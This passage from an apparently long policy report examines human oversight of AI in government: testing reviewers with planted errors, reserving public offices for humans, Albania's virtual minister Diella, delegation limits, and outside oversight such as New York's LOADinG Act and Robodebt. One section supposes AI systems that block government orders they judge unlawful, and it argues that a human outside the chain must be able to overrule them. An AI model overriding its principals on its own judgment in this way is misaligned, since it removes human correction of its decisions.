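Here p is the expected catch rate and d is the margin of error. The value of z depends on the level of confidence and is 1.96 for 95%, which means that about 95 in 100 such tests would give a range containing the true rate. For a catch rate near 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points:

**n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323**

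An agency with no idea of its catch rate should use p = 0.5, which gives the largest result, 385.

Experts would have to decide about 6,460 ordinary claims again to find 323 errors at an error rate of 5%. Planting errors takes much less work, but they must resemble the AI's real ones. If the test consists of missing signatures and impossible birth dates, officials will score well and still miss errors such as a hospital letter that the AI misread. Successful appeals can supply realistic wrong refusals, and audits of a random sample can supply wrong grants. Hardship exemptions with no agreed answer cannot serve as test cases.

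A test of this size measures the procedure but is too small to measure individual officials precisely. With 17 reviewers, each would see 19 errors, so each reviewer's catch rate would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

The test also needs claims that the AI got right. An official who rejected every AI output would get a perfect score on a test made up only of the 323 errors. By the same formula, measuring a false override rate near 2% to within one percentage point requires 753 correct cases. Even that margin may not be precise enough, because at this agency's error rate, review that catches 30% of errors stops helping once the false override rate passes 1.6%.

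Real claims give a more precise measure of false overrides, because the software records every override. If officials changed 2,450 outputs and 950 of those changes were wrong, experts could decide a random 366 of the 2,450 claims again. This would estimate the share of wrong changes to within 5 percentage points, and the false override rate to within about 0.13 points. This method doesn't work for missed errors, which are scattered among the claims that nobody changed.

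Officials would need about 269 hours to review the 323 wrong cases and 753 correct ones, which is less than a fifth of one person's working year. The agency should spread the cases over several months, because a sudden run of errors would make officials more careful than usual and the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

### Keeping test cases away from real claimants

The EDPS checklist allows planted anomalies only if the test does not affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. Changing the AI's output on a live claim would be the simplest way to plant an error, but if the reviewer missed it, the claimant would lose her benefit.

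A safer method is to build test claims from closed cases with new names, dates and addresses. A small team outside the review unit keeps the list of test claims. The software lets the official finish each one normally, then blocks the payment, the letter and any change to the claimant database. The team should check that this block works before the first test and remove the test claims from the agency's published figures afterwards. The staffing calculation should include the hours officials spend on tests, because otherwise real claimants will wait longer.

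If officials correct many errors by calling claimants, test claims will miss that part of their work unless a member of the test team answers the phone as the fictional claimant. The agency should tell officials that it runs tests, but not which claims are tests, and should show them their results soon afterwards.

### Signs of review in name only

An organisation's own account of its human review is weak evidence of how that review works in practice. In a survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. But when the ICO looked at recruitment, most employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, while the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions.

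The agency's records are a better place to look.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals take the same time for short and long files | The claims were unusually alike | Which documents the official opened |
| Many decisions give identical reasons | The same rule applied to all of them | Whether the reasons mention a fact specific to the claimant |
| An official never overrides the AI | The AI made no errors in her claims | Her results on planted errors |
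| Managers punish or reverse overrides | The overrides were wrong | A fresh decision on those claims by someone outside the unit |

An official who is really checking claims is unlikely to go long without overriding the system. If she reviews 500 claims a month at the agency, she will have about 25 errors to catch. If she has a 30% chance of catching each one, the chance that she catches none is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. A high rate of agreement is harder to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS briefing. A sudden fall in overrides is more informative, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise senior staff to investigate the cause.

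Officials can fake some of these signs once they know managers look for them. They can leave a file open for 15 minutes while doing something else, or have a language model write a different reason for each claim. A good result on planted cases is much harder to fake, because officials would have to find the errors.

A review unit's own records do not show when managers punish staff for overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The EDPS briefing reports that advisers could legally override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, staff had targets for the number of debt notices they issued, and many processed the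 notices without proper review. To find such pressure at the benefits agency, an auditor would need to read the managers' targets and emails and interview officials without their managers present.

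## Keeping public offices in human hands

In the Polish job centres, managers could make human review worthless because they had authority over the reviewers. Limits on AI therefore have to cover the people who run public bodies as well as the caseworkers who check individual claims. A legislature that wants to keep public offices human has to decide whether anyone may appoint or elect an AI to an office, whether a human office-holder may hand the office's powers to an AI, and how many humans an institution must keep. These are separate decisions because a country could bar AI from every office and still have a minister who signs whatever a system proposes, or a ministry with only one human in it.

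### Who may hold an office

Lawyers call a human being a "natural person" because the law also treats companies and some other bodies as persons. A rule that limits an office to natural persons expressly excludes AI. Germany's Stock Corporation Act, for example, allows only a natural person with full legal capacity to sit on a company's management board.

Older constitutions more often exclude AI by implication. They set a minimum age, require citizenship or an oath, and provide for the office-holder's death or illness. Their drafters assumed that candidates would be human and were not thinking about machines.

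In *Ai for President?*, Atkinson (2020) argues that an AI could one day satisfy the US Constitution's rules for the presidency. A president must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old, and a resident of the country for at least 14 years. The argument depends on the law first recognising a sufficiently advanced AI as a full legal person. Atkinson imagines President Letni, a machine built in California more than 35 years before its first campaign. Letni easily meets the age and residence rules, but whether a manufactured being is "natural born" remains disputed. In the story, voters settle the matter by electing it. Atkinson concludes that if Americans never want an AI president, they should amend the Constitution to limit the office to humans with biological brains.

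For an AI to become president, a court would have to accept unlikely readings of both "person" and "natural born". It would also have to decide what counts as the same AI over 35 years, since developers replace their models often. Atkinson himself thinks an AI president is unlikely in the near future. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which is a lot of effort for a remote risk. An ordinary statute can reserve most other offices for humans. "Natural person" would also be better wording than "biological brains", which could lead to arguments about people with electronic implants.

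### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several American states have tried to stop AI from becoming a legal person. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These laws prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and in June bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. A Kentucky legislator announced another bill in September. That bill would also stop defendants from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

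Most of these measures deal with liability and private life. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would prevent AI from being anyone's spouse. Didonna (2026) reports in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* that Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager, but only of a company. Tennessee's bill is more relevant to public office. It would exclude AI from the legal meaning of "person" and "natural person", partly in response to attempts to run AI systems for office, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*.

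A law that denies AI personhood can keep it out of office indirectly. If a state's election code allows any "person" over 18 to run for mayor, and another statute defines "person" to exclude software, software is ineligible. But a state cannot change what "person" means in the federal Constitution, so these laws would not settle Atkinson's question about the presidency.

The essay in The Regulatory Review objects that these laws permanently settle a question scientists have not answered. Ohio's bill, for instance, would declare that no AI system is conscious. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median respondent estimated a 25 to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The essay recommends that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

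Drafters can reserve public offices for humans without settling whether AI is conscious, just as parliaments exclude ten-year-olds without denying that they are conscious. The reason to exclude AI is that citizens cannot hold it to account, since a court cannot jail it and it has no career to lose. That reason would still apply if scientists concluded that some AI systems have feelings.

Minnesota Senate File 4114, introduced in March 2026, would ask voters whether to amend the state constitution to declare that AI has no right to free speech. Critics fear the amendment would restrict people who use AI to write, according to *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026). The amendment would not change who may be governor, and AI could still draft all the orders a governor signs.

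### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone furthest in presenting an AI as an office-holder. Its system, Diella, started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would handle public procurement. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW. On 18 September the avatar gave a speech in parliament, which Semini (2025) covered in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. The speech defended the appointment on the ground that the constitution "doesn’t speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood".

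The legal documents were much more cautious. Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing Rama made him responsible "for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister. According to DW, Diella was not on the 16-member cabinet list that the president approved three days later. Yet the government's website still called Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence when the Constitutional Court considered the case in May 2026, as JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* shows.

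Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no constitutional basis. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

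The court never ruled on the merits. It published its reasons on 9 November, and 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) summarises them. The disputed passages addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as legislation. The members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, because they had not shown that anyone had interfered with their own powers. Diella was not a constitutional office-holder, so the court could not review the appointment.

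The finding that matters most to a drafter is the judges' description of Diella as a program with no legal capacity. They concluded that the rules on who may be a minister did not apply to it. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the passage. Diella's lack of legal personhood thus helped the government. On the same reasoning, a law like Idaho's would not stop a governor from giving software a minister's title and work, provided that a human kept the legal responsibility.

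Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that the government could not excuse the title as a matter of image. The majority's position is defensible if Diella has no power, since a title alone takes no power from anybody. But the title may affect how people respond to a decision. A company that loses a tender may be less willing to complain if the government has told it that an incorruptible minister made the choice.

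In a separate case, Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). She had agreed to appear as an online assistant but not as a minister. Her claim is about consent and personal data, so a ruling on it would not decide whether an AI can hold office.

None of these proceedings established how much authority Diella has over tenders in practice. The court described it as a tool for processing procurement data faster. But if officials give each contract to whichever bidder it ranks first, it has a great deal of authority, and a rule about appointments would not change that.

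### Handing over the powers of an office

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. He lost, but a rule that only humans may hold office would not have prevented this arrangement if he had won, because he would have held the office and signed every document himself.

To prevent this, the law has to limit what an office-holder can hand over. English courts have long required officials to exercise a statutory discretion themselves or through someone the law allows to act for them. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to reject such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because parliament had given the decision to the housing minister. He could ask for his colleague's opinion, but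 he could not let it settle the matter.

The same principle would suit AI. A minister could consult a system as often as she liked, but a policy of always following it would be unlawful. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view, writing that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers and that responsibility always stays with the office-holder. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. The legal weight of these remarks is uncertain, since the court dismissed the case without deciding the merits.

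A minister can be legally responsible for 10,000 tenders and read none of them. A duty to give her own reasons would help by making her work out why she accepted an AI system's recommendation, but she could evade it by signing plausible reasons that a language model wrote in seconds. Legislation could therefore require her to defend important decisions in person, before a parliamentary committee or a tribunal, without the system's help. A minister who has never thought about a decision will find it hard to answer questions about the alternatives she rejected.

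Judges need a version of this rule that still lets them use the technology, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court set one out in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge may consider a risk score as one factor among several, but she may not let it determine the sentence, and she must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Green reads these conditions as leaving the score no purpose, although the court allowed it some weight. The score could still sway a judge before she writes her reasons, so a drafter could also require her to record a provisional sentence before seeing the score.

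It takes a long time to prove from records alone that an office-holder has given up her authority. Suppose the benefits agency's AI proposes 40 changes a year to the criteria it applies, two of them are bad, and the director approves all 40. A director with a 30% chance of catching each bad proposal would still miss both in about half of all years (0.7² = 49%), so one year's approvals prove little. After five years, she would have only a 3% chance of having missed all ten (0.7¹⁰). By then the bad changes would have affected hundreds of thousands of claims. An agency can test its caseworkers with planted errors within months, but a director makes few decisions, so questioning her about them is quicker.

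### How many humans an institution needs

Even if the director thinks carefully about every decision, she could be the only human left in the agency. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) argues that institutions without human staff would lose a check on abuse that most constitutions assume.

Leaders today have to act through other people, who can refuse an order, resign, or report it to a journalist or a court. Those people have personal reasons to do so, because the law can punish them individually and their families may be ashamed of them. A plot also becomes harder to keep secret as more people join it. Knowing this, leaders avoid some orders they would otherwise give. If software did the work and obeyed whoever controlled it, an unlawful order would go into effect at once and in full, and nobody inside the institution could object. This argument depends on what staff do when they receive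 an order, whereas the gradual disempowerment argument concerns the state's need for its citizens' work and taxes.

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, judged that its alarm about incoming American missiles was false. Fisher cites him as someone who refused to launch nuclear weapons, although Petrov had no order to launch any. His case is good evidence for keeping humans who can question a machine, but it does not show that staff will disobey their superiors.

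Suppose that a minister secretly tells the benefits agency to delay claims from districts that voted against the government. If n people know about the order and each has a probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| People who know about the order | If each has a 2% chance of reporting it | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
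| 3 | 6% | 27% |
| 17 | 29% | 83% |
| 100 | 87% | Over 99% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that each person decides independently. In practice, colleagues who all fear the minister, or are all loyal to him, will tend to stay silent together, so the true chance is probably lower.

Refusing an order is a weaker check than reporting it, because the person in charge can often find someone else to carry it out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army removed him, and other officers led the same troops into the city, where the troops were among the first to fire on civilians. A single report can expose an abuse, but refusal usually works only if many people refuse or the person refusing is hard to replace.

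A legal minimum number of staff would be a poor safeguard by itself. An agency could employ a hundred caseworkers who each see one claim at a time, while a single engineer delays the claims by changing a setting. The caseworkers would have no order to refuse and might never notice the pattern. The law should instead require humans at the points where an instruction takes effect, such as changing the criteria, releasing payments and sending out debt notices. Each of these points needs at least two people who do not answer to the same manager.

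### Staff who obey, take bribes or obstruct

Human staff often carry out unlawful orders. Officials in Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debt notices that had no proper basis, and Fisher concedes that soldiers commit many abuses in war. He gives examples but no estimate of how often staff refuse, so nobody can say how strong a check they are. But the check does not have to work every time, because a leader who sees a one-in-four chance of exposure may decide not to give the order.

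Corruption is a stronger objection, and it was the Albanian government's reason for creating Diella. An official who takes a bribe to favour a bidder uses the discretion that human office-holding protects. Software that applies published criteria to every bid would remove many opportunities for bribery. However, whoever controls the criteria or the data could then steer every contract, and fewer people could notice. A critique in European Western Balkans (2025) makes this argument about Albania, saying that the regime monopolises the data and no independent watchdog examines how the AI works. Patronage networks could then operate more efficiently while appearing transparent. A government can get most of the benefit by automating the scoring of bids while keeping several people who can inspect the criteria and compare them with the results.

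Staff can also obstruct lawful policies. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the US Supreme Court ruled that they could marry. A judge jailed her for contempt, and her deputies issued the licences. Legal protection should therefore cover officials who refuse unlawful orders, but not those who refuse to carry out a policy merely because they dislike it. The case also suggests that having several people who can do the same job limits obstruction as well as abuse.

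### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Fisher assumes that AI systems will do as they are told. Developers already train language models to refuse some requests, and they could train a government's systems to refuse unlawful ones. Such a system might refuse more reliably than frightened officials, since it has no job or family to protect. It could also examine every order, including those that no caseworker would see.

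Someone has to control which orders an AI system refuses. If the minister who gives an unlawful order also controls the software, he can have it retrained or replaced. Replacing a hundred officials takes longer and attracts attention. A hundred copies of one model also provide much less protection than a hundred officials, and perhaps little more than a single copy. If a false legal memo leads one copy to classify the order as lawful, it will probably have the same effect on the rest.

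It can be unclear whether a government order is lawful. An AI that blocks an order it has judged illegal exercises decision authority over an elected minister. If the AI is wrong, someone must be able to overrule it, and that person should not be the minister who gave the order. A safer design would have the AI pause the order and send it to a court or another outside body. This would add to the check that human staff provide, but it would not justify dismissing them, because people would still have to receive the AI's warnings and act on them.

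### A clause for the benefits agency

A statute for the illustrative agency could cover appointment, delegation and staffing in a few sentences:

> Only a natural person may hold an office in the agency, and nobody may present software to the public as holding one. The director must personally decide any change to the criteria that the software applies, and must defend the decision in person if the legislature asks. An instruction to always follow the software's recommendations has no effect. Two officials who report to different managers must check each change and put it into effect. Either may refuse if she reasonably believes the change is unlawful, and may report it outside the agency. The agency may not punish her for refusing or reporting.

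The second sentence of the first part deals with the Albanian problem, in which software has a title but no office. The third part would cost little. If the two officials each spent a full day on each of the 40 changes a year, the work would take 80 days, or 560 hours, and cost about $22,000 at the agency's illustrative staff costs. The protection for reporting is much less useful if only the minister's own appointees can receive reports.

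## Outside oversight of public offices that use AI

Institutional oversight means that a body outside an office controls whether and how the office uses AI. An official who suspects that the benefits agency is breaking the law needs someone outside the agency to tell. The outside body should also look for unreported problems, because many faults in an AI system cannot be seen in a single case.

Suppose the illustrative agency's AI misreads the payslips of people paid every four weeks and wrongly refuses 300 of them a year. The agency's five reviewers share 30,000 proposed refusals a year, at up to 28 a day each, so a reviewer sees one of these claims about every four working days. Even if she corrects the error, it looks like an ordinary mistake. An auditor with the agency's full data could compare refusal rates by pay cycle and find the fault quickly. A random sample of 400 refusals would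 contain only about four such claims, so the auditor might well miss the fault there.

Unlike someone who reviews individual claims, an outside body could also suspend the software until the agency fixed it, or decide that the agency should not use it at all.

### Justification and approval before use

Green proposes a two-stage process for high-stakes uses of algorithms. In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. The agency must show that the use crosses no red line and that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the amount of discretion the decision requires.

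If officials will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that they can oversee it. Green proposes that developers start with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and carry little risk, and then repeat them with the practitioners who will use the system. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that it improves human decisions and that people can oversee it as expected. The report must also explain how the agency will monitor officials afterwards, for example by tracking their overrides for racial disparities.

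In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the "notice-and-comment" procedure they already use to make regulations. Under it, an agency publishes its proposal, invites comments and explains how the final version takes account of them.

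The process puts the burden of proof on the agency. To justify human review, the agency in this example would have to publish how often its officials catch the AI's errors and how often they wrongly override it. If those figures showed that officials introduced more errors than they corrected, the approving body should reject that form of review.

The process also makes it harder for managers to blame front-line staff, because a director who signed a report saying reviewers would catch the errors has to explain why she believed they would.

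However, laboratory tests could mislead the approving body. The American social workers who improved on a child welfare algorithm probably did so because they knew what callers had just told them, information that a laboratory exercise might leave out. A small pilot with real cases, in which officials also decide each case without AI, would be a useful further step.

### What each instrument can detect

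Governments have several instruments for overseeing an office that uses AI. The table shows how they would apply to the benefits agency.

| Instrument | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Which systems the agency uses, for what, and who is responsible | Whether they work, and any system the agency leaves out |
| Impact assessment | Foreseeable harms and the results of tests before use | Faults that appear only in use |
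| Audit | Patterns across many decisions, such as refusals by pay cycle | Problems outside the auditor's instructions or data |
| Inspector who can demand documents | Ignored legal advice, targets and pressure on staff | Problems she has no reason to look for |
| Legislative hearing | Whether the minister can explain and defend the system | Technical faults that nobody has already found |
| Court case | Whether the system is lawful | Harm to people who never sue |
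| Complaint route | Errors that claimants notice | Wrong payments, and errors claimants don't know about |

These instruments work best together. An auditor can use a register to find out which systems exist and a cluster of complaints to decide where to look first. A court can order an agency to stop using a system, which a register or a hearing cannot do. Auditors and inspectors can order this only if the law gives them that power.

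Agencies usually write their own impact assessments, and they have a reason to judge their own systems favorably. An outside body should therefore be able to repeat the tests on the agency's data. It should also choose which systems to examine, since an agency would probably offer its best ones.

### New York's 2024 law

New York passed a law in 2024 that came close to Green's first stage. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023) barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits, or in ways that materially affected people's rights or welfare, without continued "meaningful human review". Agencies also had to assess each system, testing it for accuracy, bias, security and foreseeable misuse, and repeat the assessment every two years and before any material change. They had to send the assessment to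 the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before using the system, and publish it with any justified redactions. If an assessment found biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system.

The act did not include Green's second stage. Legislators would have received each assessment but could have rejected a system only by passing another law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's LOADinG Act in December 2024, and ABC News' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI* described the duties it then contained. The duties to assess and review systems were due to start a year later, but the state removed them in February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The amended act instead required agencies to list the automated tools they used in employment decisions and the state to keep an inventory of its AI systems.

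According to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a paper critical of the law from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Hochul signed an expansion in December 2025 that restored impact assessments and some human review and extended them to local government. Two months later she signed an amendment repealing them again. The governor and legislative leaders had negotiated both sets of changes in private, so the public record does not show why they dropped these duties.

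The law still bars agencies from using AI to displace public employees or take over duties they currently perform. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2026) extended these protections to county, city, town and village employees until 1 July 2028.

The Manhattan Institute argues that this prevents almost any productivity gain from AI. The objection is reasonable if the law stops an agency from automating routine work such as copying figures between forms, though the state's definition of AI excludes basic automation and systems that follow pre-recorded rules. The protections may also keep humans making some decisions, because an agency whose caseworkers now decide claims could not simply transfer that duty to AI. But they are designed for employees and their unions to use. They do not give a claimant who was refused after an AI recommendation an assessment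 to read or a right to a review.

### The US federal memorandum

Federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises them. The memorandum, numbered M-25-21, replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. It requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and, with exceptions for defence and intelligence, to publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year. Agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute.

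Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights, safety or access to services. AI used to decide claims for federal benefits or to detect benefit fraud is presumed to be high-impact. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding someone to sign the decisions.

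Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these uses. They must test the AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight, a timely human review and appeal where appropriate, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI.

The chief AI officer can waive a practice if she decides in writing that it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". She must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver with its reasons.

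Much of this oversight takes place inside the agency. The chief AI officer has to promote the use of AI but also decides on waivers from the minimum practices. The independent reviewer of an impact assessment must not have helped develop the system but works for the same agency. OMB is outside the agency, but both answer to the president. A drafter who wanted outside oversight could keep the minimum practices and let a body that answers to the legislature decide on waivers.

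### Records without a right to complain

In memorandum M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to offer appeals but notes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A claimant whose agency ignores the instruction therefore cannot rely on the memorandum in court.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) report in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that this gap is common. They studied 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. They describe North Carolina's approach as "visibility-first governance". Rules that let the state see which AI systems it runs were already binding, but AI-specific ways for people to challenge and correct decisions were still advisory. One state framework instructs agencies to notify people affected by AI but expressly gives those people no enforceable right.

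Gaikwad and colleagues see a similar pattern in federal policy. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to tell people about AI and let them opt out. M-25-21 dropped both requirements but kept the inventories. They also cite an earlier review of 45 federal AI requirements, in which reviewers using public records could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40%.

There is a reasonable case for starting with an inventory, because a state cannot provide an appeal against a system it doesn't know it has. North Carolina's 2026 roadmap also assigns the missing protections to named bodies, with dates in 2026 and 2027. But the inventory and roadmap could win public trust even if the protections never follow. Gaikwad and colleagues call this risk "legitimacy before protection". They present it as a risk to test and have not observed it.

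One suggestion is to ask of any instrument who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. A drafter can avoid a gap between the register and the complaint route by putting both in the same law, with the same starting date.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a government can ignore repeated warnings from its overseers. The scheme used simple automation, not machine learning, to compare the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with annual earnings from the tax office. If someone could not explain a difference, the system often spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

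That method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Averaging treats her as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the system calculates that she was overpaid by $425 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and bills her for $5,525 that she does not owe.

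Before Robodebt, officials investigated such differences themselves, often by contacting employers. Under the scheme, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. In 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other people with the same kind of debt never learned of the ruling. The national ombudsman investigated in the same year but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful. A Senate committee called for the scheme to be halted, but the government refused. Averaging continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

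When it approved a settlement in 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had misled the ombudsman. It recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and business rules open to independent experts. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle. It replaced the tribunal in October 2024 and began consulting on the legal framework a month later.

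Robodebt had many overseers, but those who found the fault could not stop the scheme, and the government kept their findings from spreading. An oversight law should therefore require an agency that loses a case about its software to publish the ruling and either appeal it or apply it to everyone affected.

Democratic approval might not have stopped Robodebt, because elected ministers approved it to save money. The written justification in Green's first stage would have helped more. A trial on past cases with known fortnightly earnings would have exposed the false debts, and publishing the legal advice would have made the scheme hard to defend.

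A law limited to AI could miss a rule-based system like Robodebt. M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by humans, while New York's original act covered them. Drafters should define the covered systems by their effect on people rather than by the technology they use.

### Delay and paperwork

Oversight can also delay useful tools. Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, argues in an essay in *The Digitalist Papers* that sensible safeguards become rigid as they pass down through a bureaucracy. Federal security law gives software teams about 300 controls and expects them to choose the relevant ones, but managers who don't understand the choice make teams implement all 300, because nobody is blamed for being too careful. The teams then have less time for testing, which makes the software less secure.

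Pahlka expects AI rules to follow the same path. She cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that notice-and-comment rulemaking takes four years on average. That delay is a serious problem for Green, who recommends the procedure for state and federal agencies. If the illustrative agency's officials make 3,000 more wrong decisions a year without the AI, a four-year review would lead to 12,000 extra wrong decisions, and the AI would be obsolete by the end of it. A 90-day review would lead to about 740.

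Green's process could therefore have a deadline, and the approving body could approve a use of AI instead of a particular model. The agency could then adopt a new version without another vote if it passed the same published tests. Low-stakes uses should need no approval. Pahlka's example is the US Postal Service, which has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s and would be severely disrupted if it had to pause them for a review.

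The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, because an agency can complete an impact assessment without learning whether its system works. An overseer who checks only that the form is filled in encourages this. The overseer should ask for results, such as the error rate for each group of claimants and the share of planted errors that are caught. These figures take more work to produce than a form, but a competent manager would want them anyway.

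Pahlka accepts that AI in government needs constraints, but she is mainly concerned that agencies have too few people who understand technology and too many whose job is to stop things. Giving an outside body more lawyers and no engineers would make that imbalance worse. With engineers, the body could rerun an agency's tests instead of demanding another report.

### Overseers who can be dismissed or ignored

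A government can remove its overseers or refuse to cooperate with them. In *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe how the Trump administration fired inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies. They write that the administration and its Department of Government Efficiency also avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements while expanding the use of AI. They conclude that agencies need ethical rules enforced by independent inspectors and backed by law.

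But the law already required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken this law when he removed the inspectors general, but she did not give them their jobs back, so the legal protection did little to keep them in office.

A stronger law would have the legislature appoint the inspector for a fixed term and set her budget separately from those of the agencies she oversees. It could also make each approval for high-stakes AI expire after two years unless she renews it. A minister who dismissed her would gain nothing by leaving the post empty, because the agency would soon lose its legal authority to use the software. Claimants should be able to enforce the expiry rule in court without the minister's cooperation. If the same party controls the government and the legislature,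 it could still appoint a compliant inspector, but claimants and the courts would remain a separate check.

If an approval expires while the inspector's post is empty because legislators cannot agree on a candidate, the agency may have to switch off a system that works well. Even an independent inspector will hesitate to suspend faulty software if the agency's officials can no longer decide 100,000 claims a year without it.

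## Keeping officials able to do the work without AI

The strong clause for the illustrative benefits agency requires a reviewer who is trained to decide claims without the software. When the agency first installs its AI, most of its officials meet that standard. A few years later fewer of them may, for reasons that the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* sets out:

1. An official can spot a wrong refusal only if she knows how to decide a claim.
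2. She learned this by deciding claims, and she stays in practice by deciding more of them.
3. The AI now does most of that work, so she seldom works out a claim for herself.
4. Her ability to spot errors declines, although the law still relies on it.

Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. A better AI can make deskilling worse, because an agency trusts it with more of the work.

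### Experienced staff and newcomers

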